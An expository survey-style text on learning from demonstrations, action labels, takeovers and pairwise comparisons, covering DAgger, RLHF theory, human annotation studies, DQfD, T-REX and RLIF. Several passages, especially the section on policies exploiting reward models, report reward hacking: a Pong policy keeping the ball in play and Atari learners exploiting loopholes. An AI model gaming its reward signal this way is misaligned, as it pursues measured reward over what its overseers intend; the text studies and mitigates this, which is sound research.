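DAgger would collect 200 action labels from two attempts of 100 decisions each. With three possible actions, these labels contain at most 317 bits of information. A comparison of the two attempts contains at most one bit, and that bit depends on all 200 decisions.

Suppose one attempt steers left at the cliff bend and the other goes straight, which costs 1 more. In each attempt, each of the other 99 decisions adds an independent random cost with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even a teacher that always prefers the lower total picks the attempt that went left only 59% of the time. Distinguishing this from chance takes about 110 such pairs, by the 1.96-standard-error test used for action comparisons. With ten decisions per attempt, it would take about 12. A single label from teacher A would be enough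 to learn A's choice.

Credit assignment means deciding which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. A reward model makes this manageable by estimating the costs of all decisions from the same answers, so the 110 comparisons also provide evidence about every other place where the attempts differ.

Shorter clips narrow the problem down. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, while single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. However, the likelihood counts only the costs inside the clip. If a clip ends as the wheels leave the road, nearly all the cost of the fall comes after it. Unless other clips show that cost, the teacher again has to foresee it.

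DPO doesn't divide the credit among an answer's tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each update pushes all the terms for the preferred answer up with the same weight and pushes all the terms for the other answer down, including those for tokens that were good.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret bounds for learning from one answer per pair of attempts. They assume a logistic link and a score that is a weighted sum of d known features of the whole attempt, with unknown weights. The features don't have to break down by decision, so "never braked hard" could be one of them. If the learner knows how its actions change the state, the regret is at most of order

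|S| T d √N

where |S| is the number of states, leaving out logarithmic factors. If it has to learn that too, the bound becomes

(√d + T² + |S|) √(dN) + √(|S||A|TN)

With 10 features, 50 states, 3 actions and 100 decisions, the second bound guarantees an average regret below 1 only after about a billion rounds, so it is mainly useful for showing that learning is possible.

Wang and colleagues take a more general route, which lets existing reinforcement learning algorithms work with comparisons. A program between the algorithm and the teacher stores one early attempt as a baseline, along with every candidate reward function that fits the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the program does the following:

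1. It calculates how much the remaining functions disagree about the difference between the new attempt and the baseline.
2. If they nearly agree, it returns that difference as the reward without asking.
3. Otherwise, it has the teacher compare the two attempts m times and uses the link function to turn the preference rate into a reward.
4. It then discards any function that no longer fits.

The algorithm needs exactly as many attempts as its own guarantee requires with true rewards, provided that it can tolerate errors of up to g in them. The number of questions is at most of order

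d² / (α²g²)

where d is now the eluder dimension of the candidate functions and α is the smallest slope of the link function over all possible differences. The number of questions therefore doesn't grow with the number of attempts. It would if the teacher had to judge every attempt. Learning a complete reward function beforehand would avoid that, but Wang and colleagues point out that collecting the right attempts for it is at least as hard an exploration problem as reinforcement learning itself.

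Like AURORAE's guarantee, this one assumes realizability and a known link function. It also requires the m answers to be independent, which is doubtful if the same person answers the same question m times.

The slope α can make the number of questions enormous. If a logistic teacher judges ten-decision drives on the original cost scale, two drives can differ by 10. The curve is almost flat there, so the factor 1/α² is about 485 million. For 100 decisions, it has 87 digits. If the noise depended on costs divided by the horizon, the factors would be only about 2,600 and 260,000. As with AURORA, the theory works worst for the most consistent teachers, because when one attempt wins almost every time, its winning rate doesn't show whether it is better by 10 or by 20.

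This is a realistic problem for language models, because one answer is often clearly better than another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents what it describes as the first algorithm of its kind whose guarantee doesn't grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also avoids the exponential, but its regret grows faster than √N, for example as N^(2/3) when λ = 1, and the paper conjectures that this trade-off is unavoidable. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another approach, which is to measure regret by how often the teacher would prefer a better policy. A policy that always loses then counts the same whether it is worse by 10 or by 20.

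Some theoretical methods also take a great deal of computation. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem at every step, although it selects informative comparisons and collects them in batches so that several people can answer in parallel.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards. Their baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner has to find good behaviour without help, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are as useful as a teacher who can demonstrate or take over.

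Comparisons can also capture preferences that no reward function can explain, such as preferences that form a cycle and so leave no best policy in the usual sense. The von Neumann winner is a policy, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half the time against any other. In a symmetrical cycle of three policies, it picks each a third of the time. When preferences depend only on how attempts end, two copies of a learner can find the von Neumann winner by competing. The copy whose attempt the teacher prefers gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.

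### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks with a hidden reward function and on new behaviours with no reward function. The table gives the number of human comparisons per task.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated control tasks | 700 | nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | substantial learning on most, but often below training on the true reward |
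| Repeated backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | consistent, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | learned with under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | almost exactly level for much of the time |

The human results come from a single run per task, and the researchers themselves answered the questions for the new behaviours and two of the control tasks. They removed early endings from the episodes, because an attempt that stops when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad. The comparisons were therefore the learner's only feedback on its performance, but it needed a lot of practice, including 4 million frames for the Enduro behaviour.

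The learned reward was sometimes better for training than the true one. With 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, the control policies did slightly better than policies trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigned reward earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to true reward. In ordinary Enduro, a learner rarely passes a car by chance. People tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm. In Q*bert, however, the learner never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

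In one test of what a learner loses without numbers, the researchers trained a reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons. On the control tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a program can derive them from the totals, probably because rewards varied widely in scale and this made the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers limited the size of the rewards, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

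### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of additional comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the teacher, and its scores defined the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of the teacher's comparisons. They then had each small model pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest true quality its picks reached at any number of answers.

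This peak rose roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Only the larger models provided clear evidence for √log M over log M.

M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M random answers is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, so no method can gain more than that from the comparisons. Increasing the number of pairs 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the limit requires increasing the number of comparisons from M to roughly M⁴.

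The trend stayed much the same when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so their results don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

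Because the curve is so flat, choosing slightly better questions can replace a great deal of data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains the reward model and the language model continuously as people's choices come in, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to pick informative pairs. With fewer than 20,000 choices, its learner matched a conventional one that had used 200,000 collected in advance. If both learners followed the √log M curve, the first would need a gain only about 11% higher than the conventional learner's at 20,000 comparisons to do this.

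*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also finds that random pairs are wasteful when human time is scarce, and that adaptive selection does better. But the selection rule matters. When Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the results on some tasks were worse than with random pairs.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

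Even small errors in a reward model can mislead a search over many policies for the lowest predicted cost. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and the reward model's error for each has a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the lowest predicted cost will look about 3.2 better than it is. If some policies are worse than the rest, the search may choose one of them because the model happens to underestimate its cost by a lot.

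Training makes the reward model's errors larger by moving the policy away from the comparison data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that an optimised policy may favour answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons, where the reward model had little data to learn from. Behaviour cloning has the same problem of covariate shift, but there it is the policy that meets inputs unlike its training data, and here it is the reward model.

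Christiano and colleagues saw the effect when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned to reward not losing points but not scoring them, so the policy learned to keep the ball in play indefinitely. To avoid this, they collected comparisons of the learner's latest attempts throughout training, much as DAgger does with labels.

With a fixed reward model, true quality usually rises at first and then stalls or falls, while the predicted reward keeps rising. According to Aouad and colleagues, Gao and others found in 2023 that this initial rise follows the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Later work found a similar rise and fall in direct methods like DPO, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the divergence grow only in proportion to log M.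 A smaller divergence misses some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks optimising the reward model's errors.

Retraining the reward model on known exploits may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a new reward model on the exploits that a policy had found. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons. As the predicted reward of a policy trained against it rose, the policy still improved and then got worse on a separate evaluation, and most of its exploits were new. This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because retraining once corrects only the errors that one policy found, while asking the teacher for comparisons throughout training also covers the policy's new behaviour.

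The paper's own method searches for exploits during training and adds a penalty for each, without retraining the reward model or restarting the policy. Another option is to penalise answers whose reward estimates are uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, for linear rewards, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, but only if the comparisons cover the relevant answers.

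## What people can answer, how fast and how reliably

The practical argument for comparisons, and Sekhari and colleagues' reason for using them, is that judging is easier than doing. If so, people should make comparisons faster than they give other kinds of answers, or with fewer errors. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for translation than for robots.

### Labels without the feel of the controls

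People can label actions quickly when they do it continuously, as in the kart experiments, but the lack of feedback that Kelly and colleagues objected to makes the labels hard to get right. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes using DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. After the first round, the learner flew the drone while a pilot moved a joystick to show the correct turns. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how hard it should turn, and often moved the joystick too far. The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected.

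To help with the first problem, the researchers added a line to the camera image that showed roughly where the pilot's command would take the drone. To help with the second, they replayed the footage at a third of its speed, so a minute of flight took three minutes to label. They report that the line improved the labels but don't say by how much. After three rounds, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures in a dense forest. The pilot managed only about 80, mostly because thin branches and leaves are hard to see in the camera image, which also makes it hard to give correct labels for avoiding them.

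In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured how well robots learn from such labels. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts.

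Five of the students later demonstrated the task again and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. The correlation between their labels and their original commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, so the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in the rotation commands and 5% in the extension commands. Some of the mismatch may come from switching from a game controller to a mouse.

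The robot's own attempts also took it into states that required complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn, and this may have contributed to the lower success rate. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of poor labels. It also doesn't show which kind of teaching was faster, because Laskey and colleagues give only the average length of a whole session, two hours.

A takeover avoids the labelling problem, because the person sees and feels the effect of each command. The drone's pilot could take over to prevent a crash, so the data covered only the states the drone reached before it got into serious trouble. Ross and colleagues point out that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within this safe region.

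There is less evidence on how consistently people take over. Hoque and colleagues counted takeovers and human actions for ThriftyDAgger, but those counts don't show whether two people would take over at the same moment or steer the same way. Their experiment with fleets of robots suggests that constant watching can take up more of a person's time than the takeovers.

### Comparing against scoring

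The clearest evidence that comparisons are easy comes from seven experiments on small, quick judgements, reported in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, judged such things as the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between cities and the pitch of piano notes. Some gave a number for each item, and others compared two items. Comparing was faster in all seven experiments. In six of them, it also produced fewer errors than using workers' numbers to work out which item was larger.

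This last result is possible, even though a program can derive comparisons from scores, because the derived comparisons are only as good as the scores, and people make different errors when they score than when they compare. One person's 7 may be another's 5, and the same person may become stricter during a session, but neither matters when one person sees both items together. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that a single score is often much noisier than a single comparison, but that comparisons give better estimates only if their own noise is low enough.

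Comparisons have less of an advantage for longer material. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 people rate translated sentences from 1 to 5 and 14 people compare the same translations in pairs. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had 10 people correct some translations and only mark the wrong words in others. Both teams then trained a translation model on the answers.

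| Answer | Agreement between people | Agreement with own earlier answers | BLEU before training | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Comparison | 0.24 | 0.51 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Marking errors | 0.20 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Correction | 0.54 | 0.82 | 23.9 | 24.6 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two experiments used different models and translated in opposite directions, so the BLEU scores in the first two rows aren't comparable with those in the last two.

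People agreed with each other about equally often whether they rated or compared. They were more consistent with their own earlier answers when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found comparing only slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on average against 4.8 for rating, on a scale where 10 means very easy. The test favored comparisons, because the researchers had picked the pairs that differed most on an automatic measure of quality.

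Ratings nevertheless led to a slightly better translation model. This may be partly because covering the same material took 1,000 ratings but only 500 comparisons, counting repeats. Without times for the two tasks, we can't tell which improved the model more per hour of work. A program can also correct for harsh or generous raters by rescaling each person's scores, which raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. There is no similar correction for comparisons.

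Agreement rose further when the researchers kept only the most consistent people, to 0.51 among the eight remaining raters and 0.39 among the five remaining people who made comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives the same figures in support of ratings, but they appear to come from this experiment, so they aren't independent confirmation. The model trained on the more consistent ratings did no better, again with a BLEU score of 28.1.

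### Pointing out a mistake or fixing it

The experiment with corrections and markings is a more direct test of whether judging is easier than doing. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, and about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. (Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is more than their own figures show.)

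Training on about 1,040 marked sentences raised the BLEU score as much as training on the same number of corrected ones. In about the time it took to mark all the sentences, annotators could correct only a fifth of them, and training on that fifth gave a score of 24.1 instead of 24.6. Marking was therefore the better use of their time. Randomly placed marks also gave only 24.1, so the position of the marks mattered too.

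BLEU may understate the benefit of corrections. When three people compared a sample of the new translations with those of the original model, they preferred the new translation in 49.1% of cases after training on corrections and in 43.0% after training on markings. But after either kind of training, they judged 64% to 65% of the new translations at least as good as the old ones, so the difference is not large.

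Judging was faster but less reliable. People agreed much more closely on how much of a sentence to correct than on how much of it to mark as wrong. The markings were evidently still useful for training despite the low agreement. Like the result with the more consistent raters, this suggests that agreement between people is a poor guide to how much a learner will gain from their answers.

Annotators left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and some of their corrections replaced wording that was already fine. Marking, however, gave them no way to show that a word was missing or that the word order was wrong. When annotators could choose a method for each sentence, they chose marking 62% of the time, although most said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

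When people only mark the errors in a translation, a language model may be able to correct them. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a pilot study on technical texts, a model received a translation with the errors marked, along with similar examples that people had already corrected. It then made focused corrections to the marked words.

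These results support the idea that judging can take less effort than doing, but they don't establish it for comparisons. A marking shows where the mistake is, while a comparison of two translations shows only which is better overall.

### How long a comparison takes

The time per comparison varies widely in robotics. In Christiano and colleagues' work, 800 comparisons of a robot running on one leg took under an hour, or less than 4.5 seconds each. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants completed about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds. By then they were severely fatigued, and the researchers stopped each session. Comparing every pair once would have taken 153 answers, or nearly two hours at the same pace.

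Several things could explain the tenfold difference. Christiano and colleagues judged very short clips and knew exactly what they were looking for. The participants with paralysis watched videos of an assistive task and had to decide what they personally preferred. In the study's own method, people comment in ordinary language instead, and they gave between 4 and 226 words.

Choosing questions carefully, as AURORA does, reduces their number but can make each one harder, because the remaining questions tend to be about actions of similar value. In the 2018 translation experiment, people had the most trouble with pairs of translations that were similar or similarly bad.

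Niu and Gu provide a little evidence of the same problem with action labels. One version of their method started the robot where several policies' actions differed most. The five participants said this version was more physically demanding and took more effort than plain DAgger, and they felt less successful. But the robot also learned less well, which may have influenced their ratings.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

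People can only correct or compare what they notice. In the 2020 translation experiment, the model changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the annotators did not correct it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that annotators often left such errors of meaning uncorrected when a sentence read smoothly and had more obvious mistakes elsewhere. The annotators also did not have the video or full transcript of the talk, so they sometimes lacked the information to translate correctly.

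A comparison might have exposed this error, but only if the other translation had used the right name. People in the 2018 experiment could say that they had no preference between two translations, but not whether both were right or both were bad.

The greater danger is that two options look equally good but have very different consequences. On the cliff road, a slightly wider turn might look as safe as a tighter one but take the car over the edge two seconds later. Someone comparing the two turns would have to predict this, whereas a driver demonstrating the route would see the edge approaching and steer away.

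Labelling the learner's states also takes foresight, as the drone pilot's excessive turns show. Comparing finished attempts takes much less foresight because the consequences are usually visible. Judging an action can therefore be harder than demonstrating it if the person has to imagine what will happen next.

There is little direct evidence on how well people can judge the long-term value of an action. In the motorway study by Myers and colleagues, the learner required an estimate of how accurate its passengers' answers would be, and the researchers set it to match their own beliefs about how well people make this judgement. They measured the resulting drives and people's opinions of them, but not how often passengers picked the action that was better for them in the long run.

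### What simulated teachers leave out

Much of the evidence on feedback types comes from programs acting as the teacher. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types in ten simulated environments. These were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" (which score a whole group of similar states and actions) and comparisons of such groups. The other five types matched or beat ordinary comparisons, and descriptions and group comparisons generally did best. In two environments, noise harmed reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more than those trained on descriptions.

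A program can produce a description by averaging the true reward over the group, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how a person would do it. Their program also left out any pair of clips whose rewards differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If rewards follow a bell curve, this removes only about 6% of random pairs, but people would find those pairs the hardest to compare.

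The biggest difference from a human study is that the simulated answers take up no one's time. Every feedback type had 10,000 examples. At 44 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 122 hours, and the same number of corrections could take far longer. The results therefore show how much a learner can gain from a given number of answers, but not from an hour of someone's time. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with people to make the simulations more realistic.

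Simulated errors also tend to be random, and a learner with enough data can average them out. In one of Laskey and colleagues' simulations, a program gave a random label 30% of the time, and DAgger still did as well as learning from demonstrations. With their human teachers, labelling gave much worse results. A pilot who turns too hard at every tree teaches the drone to do the same, and more labels don't correct the error.

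In other cases, a simulation predicts the human result well. In the 2018 translation experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues also had a program judge the same translations by comparing them with human translations. Training on its scores gave a BLEU score of 28.2, and training on its comparisons gave 27.8, almost the same as training on people's answers. When the program could score an unlimited number of new translations, the BLEU score rose to 32.5. Human error therefore held the learner back much less than the shortage of answers did, probably because the researchers had combined several people's answers for each translation.

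Feedback can't always be collected this carefully. An earlier project used 148,000 star ratings from a shopping site's users to try to improve translations of its product titles. Simulated feedback had worked for the same kind of text, but the users' ratings didn't, and the researchers concluded that the ratings were too unreliable. They switched to signals from how people used the site's search.

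## Choosing a method for the teacher at hand

Some methods won't work with a given teacher, however well they perform elsewhere, because the teacher can't do what they require. In the table, "action comparisons" means AURORAE and "whole-attempt comparisons" means methods like RLHF. A method needs restarts if it has to return to the same state to try another action.

| Method | Teacher's answer | Cost signal | Teacher in control | Restarts | Guarantee compares the learner with | Can it beat the teacher? | Main assumption |
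|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | recorded actions | no | throughout, before training | no | the teacher | not by design | the policy class contains the teacher's policy |
| DAgger | action labels in the learner's states | no | first round only | no | the teacher | not by design | the class can fit the labels, and the teacher can recover from mistakes |
| AggreVaTe | none, or an estimated cost | yes | from a random decision to the end | no | the teacher | yes | the learner will do about as well as the teacher afterwards |
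| LOLS | none | yes | in a share β of the roll-outs | yes | the teacher and the learner's own one-step changes | yes | changing one decision at a time leads to a good policy |
| Action comparisons | which of two actions is better if the teacher continues | no | never | no | the teacher | yes | the model class contains the true preferences, with a known link |
| Whole-attempt comparisons | which of two attempts is better | no | never | no | the best policy | yes | the model class contains the true reward, with a known link |

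### What 200 attempts provide

Suppose a learner makes 200 attempts of 100 decisions each, with five possible actions at every decision. For behaviour cloning, the teacher makes the 200 attempts instead.

| Method | Feedback | Decisions the teacher makes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 200 × 100 = 20,000 recorded actions | 20,000 |
| DAgger | 200 × 100 = 20,000 labels | none after round 1 |
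| AggreVaTe | 200 × 1 = 200 measured costs | 200 × 49.5 = 9,900 |
| LOLS (β = 0.5) | 200 × 100 × 5 = 100,000 measured costs | 50,000 × 49.5 = 2,475,000 |
| Action comparisons | at most 200 × 100 = 20,000 answers | none |
| Whole-attempt comparisons | 200 / 2 = 100 answers | none |

The figure of 49.5 is the average number of decisions left after a trial action at a random point in the attempt. To measure 20,000 costs, AggreVaTe would need 20,000 attempts and 990,000 teacher decisions. LOLS gets more from the same 200 attempts only because it restarts from every state they reach. Its roll-outs add almost five million decisions, and the teacher makes half of them.

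AURORAE would probably make all 20,000 of its queries, because each of its 100 copies processes only 200 states, too few to rule out any preference function at the published tolerance.

The counts don't show how much information each answer contains. The 20,000 labels contain up to 46,000 bits, while the 100 verdicts on whole attempts contain at most 100. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. However, labels from the same attempt repeat much of the same information, because neighbouring states look alike.

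The counts also don't measure the teacher's time. At the kart game's five decisions a second, an attempt lasts 20 seconds, so a person could label all 200 attempts in about 67 minutes. Watching them once to compare them in pairs would take just as long. For AggreVaTe, the teacher would have to drive for 33 minutes to produce 200 examples and 55 hours to produce 20,000. The teacher's share of LOLS would take about 138 hours, and 20,000 action comparisons at 4.5 seconds each would take 25 hours. Most of these differences matter much less if the teacher is a program.

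### What to settle first

If the teacher can't do the task, comparisons are the only option in the first table. It is then safer to have the teacher compare whole attempts than single actions, because AURORAE assumes that the teacher judges each action by how well the teacher itself would carry on from there. The typical sign of trouble with comparisons alone is that every attempt fails, so the teacher can only choose between failures. When training against a reward model, the sign is that the predicted reward keeps rising while the attempts get worse.

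A teacher that can do the task should usually record demonstrations first. If the cloned policy agrees with held-out recordings but fails soon after its first mistake, it needs feedback on the states it reaches. DAgger is enough if the teacher can label those states accurately. If a person's labels are inconsistent or make the learner swerve, takeovers are probably better.

A teacher that can take over from the learner can also be used for AggreVaTe, as long as there is a way to measure the resulting cost. A language model that returns only text can serve as this teacher, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities.

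Measured costs are worth the extra work mainly when some mistakes are much worse than others, or when the teacher also makes mistakes. When a DAgger learner needs measured costs, it agrees with the teacher more often each round, but its total cost stays the same or rises. If all mistakes matter about equally and the teacher is good, the teacher's time is better spent providing labels.

The choice also depends on whether the learner can safely try bad actions, as AggreVaTe, LOLS and AURORAE require. On a real road, a safety driver would cut the worst trials short. If the developers then discard those trials, the dataset loses the high costs that the learner most needs to learn from, and dangerous actions look untested rather than bad. Methods that use labels or takeovers are safer here, although the learner still has to drive.

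The last question is whether the teacher is good enough to copy. If a learner stops improving at about the teacher's total cost, more labels may not help. AggreVaTe can correct single decisions, but it fails if the learner can't carry on as the teacher would. To check for this, the learner can finish some attempts from states where the teacher has already done so. If its costs are much higher than the teacher's recorded costs, it is being trained to make decisions that suit a teacher it can't match.

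LOLS addresses this problem by including the learner's own roll-outs. Its warning sign is that the teacher's and learner's roll-outs favour different actions in many states, which keeps the training loss high even with more data. D²LOLS avoids this conflict by switching between the two kinds of roll-out instead of mixing them. The warning sign for AURORAE is that the learner stops asking questions but keeps failing at the same place, which suggests that its model of the teacher is wrong.

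### Demonstrations followed by practice

These choices can be combined. A learner that practises with a measured reward can also use recordings from a teacher who is otherwise unavailable. Hester and colleagues' DQfD first trains on demonstrations and then practises with the true reward. It keeps the demonstrations in its training data permanently, with an extra loss that pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above the others by a set margin.

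On 42 Atari games, DQfD had a higher average score than pure imitation in 39 but beat the best demonstration in only 14. The same kind of learner without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, so the demonstrations mostly reduced the amount of practice the learner needed.

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the true reward in DQfD with a reward model trained on comparisons. In each of nine Atari games, their learner first imitated an expert's demonstrations. It then practised while an annotator compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game, each clip about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments the annotator was a program with access to the true score.

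Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most where good behaviour was hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress with comparisons alone. In Q*bert, it did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they made performance worse in Enduro, probably because the expert played rather badly.

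Ibarz and colleagues say that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach the same performance. Their summary across games measures this time by the number of comparisons, so it leaves out the time spent recording demonstrations. This omission is probably minor. The four Beamrider demonstrations, for example, contain 38,665 steps, or about three-quarters of an hour of play, while 3,400 comparisons at 4.5 seconds each would take more than four hours.

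A program can also generate comparisons from the demonstrations by ranking each expert clip above one of the learner's early clips. This helped in the three games where exploration was hardest. In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons had seriously damaged what the learner gained from imitation, and the automatic ones prevented this. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons hurt performance because the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks. Automatic comparisons therefore rely on the teacher being worth copying, even though the method is supposed to improve on the teacher.

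Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To encourage exploration, they tended to prefer clips in which the learner seemed to be heading in a promising direction, but this trapped the learner in repetitive, unproductive behaviour. The demonstrations were a better guide to where to explore.

The comparisons also had to continue during training. Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward models from successful runs and trained new learners from scratch on them without further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners found loopholes in the reward models and did much worse than the original ones. A reward model that works for one learner may be unsafe to reuse for another.

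### Ranking the demonstrations themselves

When there are many demonstrations of uneven quality and nobody is available during training, T-REX can use a ranking of the demonstrations to learn what the demonstrators were trying to do. The method, introduced by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trains a reward model to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward, and then trains a policy on that reward. It needs a record of what happened in each demonstration, but not of the demonstrator's actions.

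T-REX used 12 ranked demonstrations per game in most of its Atari tests. These form 66 pairs, and the complete ranking contains at most 29 bits of information. To get more training examples, T-REX cut thousands of pairs of short clips from the demonstrations. In each pair, the clip from the better demonstration started no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one, which biased the reward model toward rewarding progress.

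The learner outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the learner scored 221 and the best demonstration 32. However, the demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were deliberately poor, so the results don't show that T-REX would improve on a competent teacher. When novice human players gave the demonstrations, the learner beat the best one in three of five games.

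Two of the other scores show how far the learner's behaviour can depart from the demonstrations. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 while the best demonstration scored 800, but it did so mostly by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstrator had done. In Hero, it scored zero while the best demonstration scored 13,235. T-REX does not query the teacher during training, so nobody can correct its reward model when the policy starts to exploit it.

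The rankings don't have to be perfect. On a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. For Atari, online workers compared videos of the demonstrations, with six answers per pair. The majority answer was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. If the demonstrations come from someone who is still learning, the order in which they were recorded can replace the ranking. Brown and colleagues assumed that later attempts were better and got mostly comparable results on the simulated robots.

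Brown and colleagues argue that DQfD's margin loss, which Ibarz and colleagues also use, holds the learner back by always favouring the demonstrator's actions. This is plausible when the demonstrator is poor. But Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing the loss out during training and saw no significant improvement, so it is probably not the main limit on their results.

### Takeovers as a sign of mistakes

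A takeover provides a correction, and its timing also shows that something was going wrong. *Learning to Fold* therefore ignores the robot's actions in the seconds before a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes its only reward from the timing. The action just before a takeover gets −1 and every other action gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to avoid takeovers.

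Suppose a passenger on the cliff road grabs the wheel whenever the car reaches the verge, but steers back badly. HG-DAgger would train the car to copy the bad steering, whereas RLIF can train it to stay off the verge. With RLIF, the passenger needs to recognise trouble but doesn't need to drive well.

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation by separating the teacher's skill from its judgement. One policy supplied the corrections, and a separate value function determined when the teacher took over. If the teacher's action had a higher value than the learner's by more than a set amount, the teacher took over with high probability, for example 95%. Each takeover was therefore close to an answer in a comparison between the learner's action and the teacher's.

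The table shows scores for turning a pen in a robot hand and for two walking robots. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, and the percentages are the teacher's own performance.

| Task and teacher | RLIF, timed by value | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
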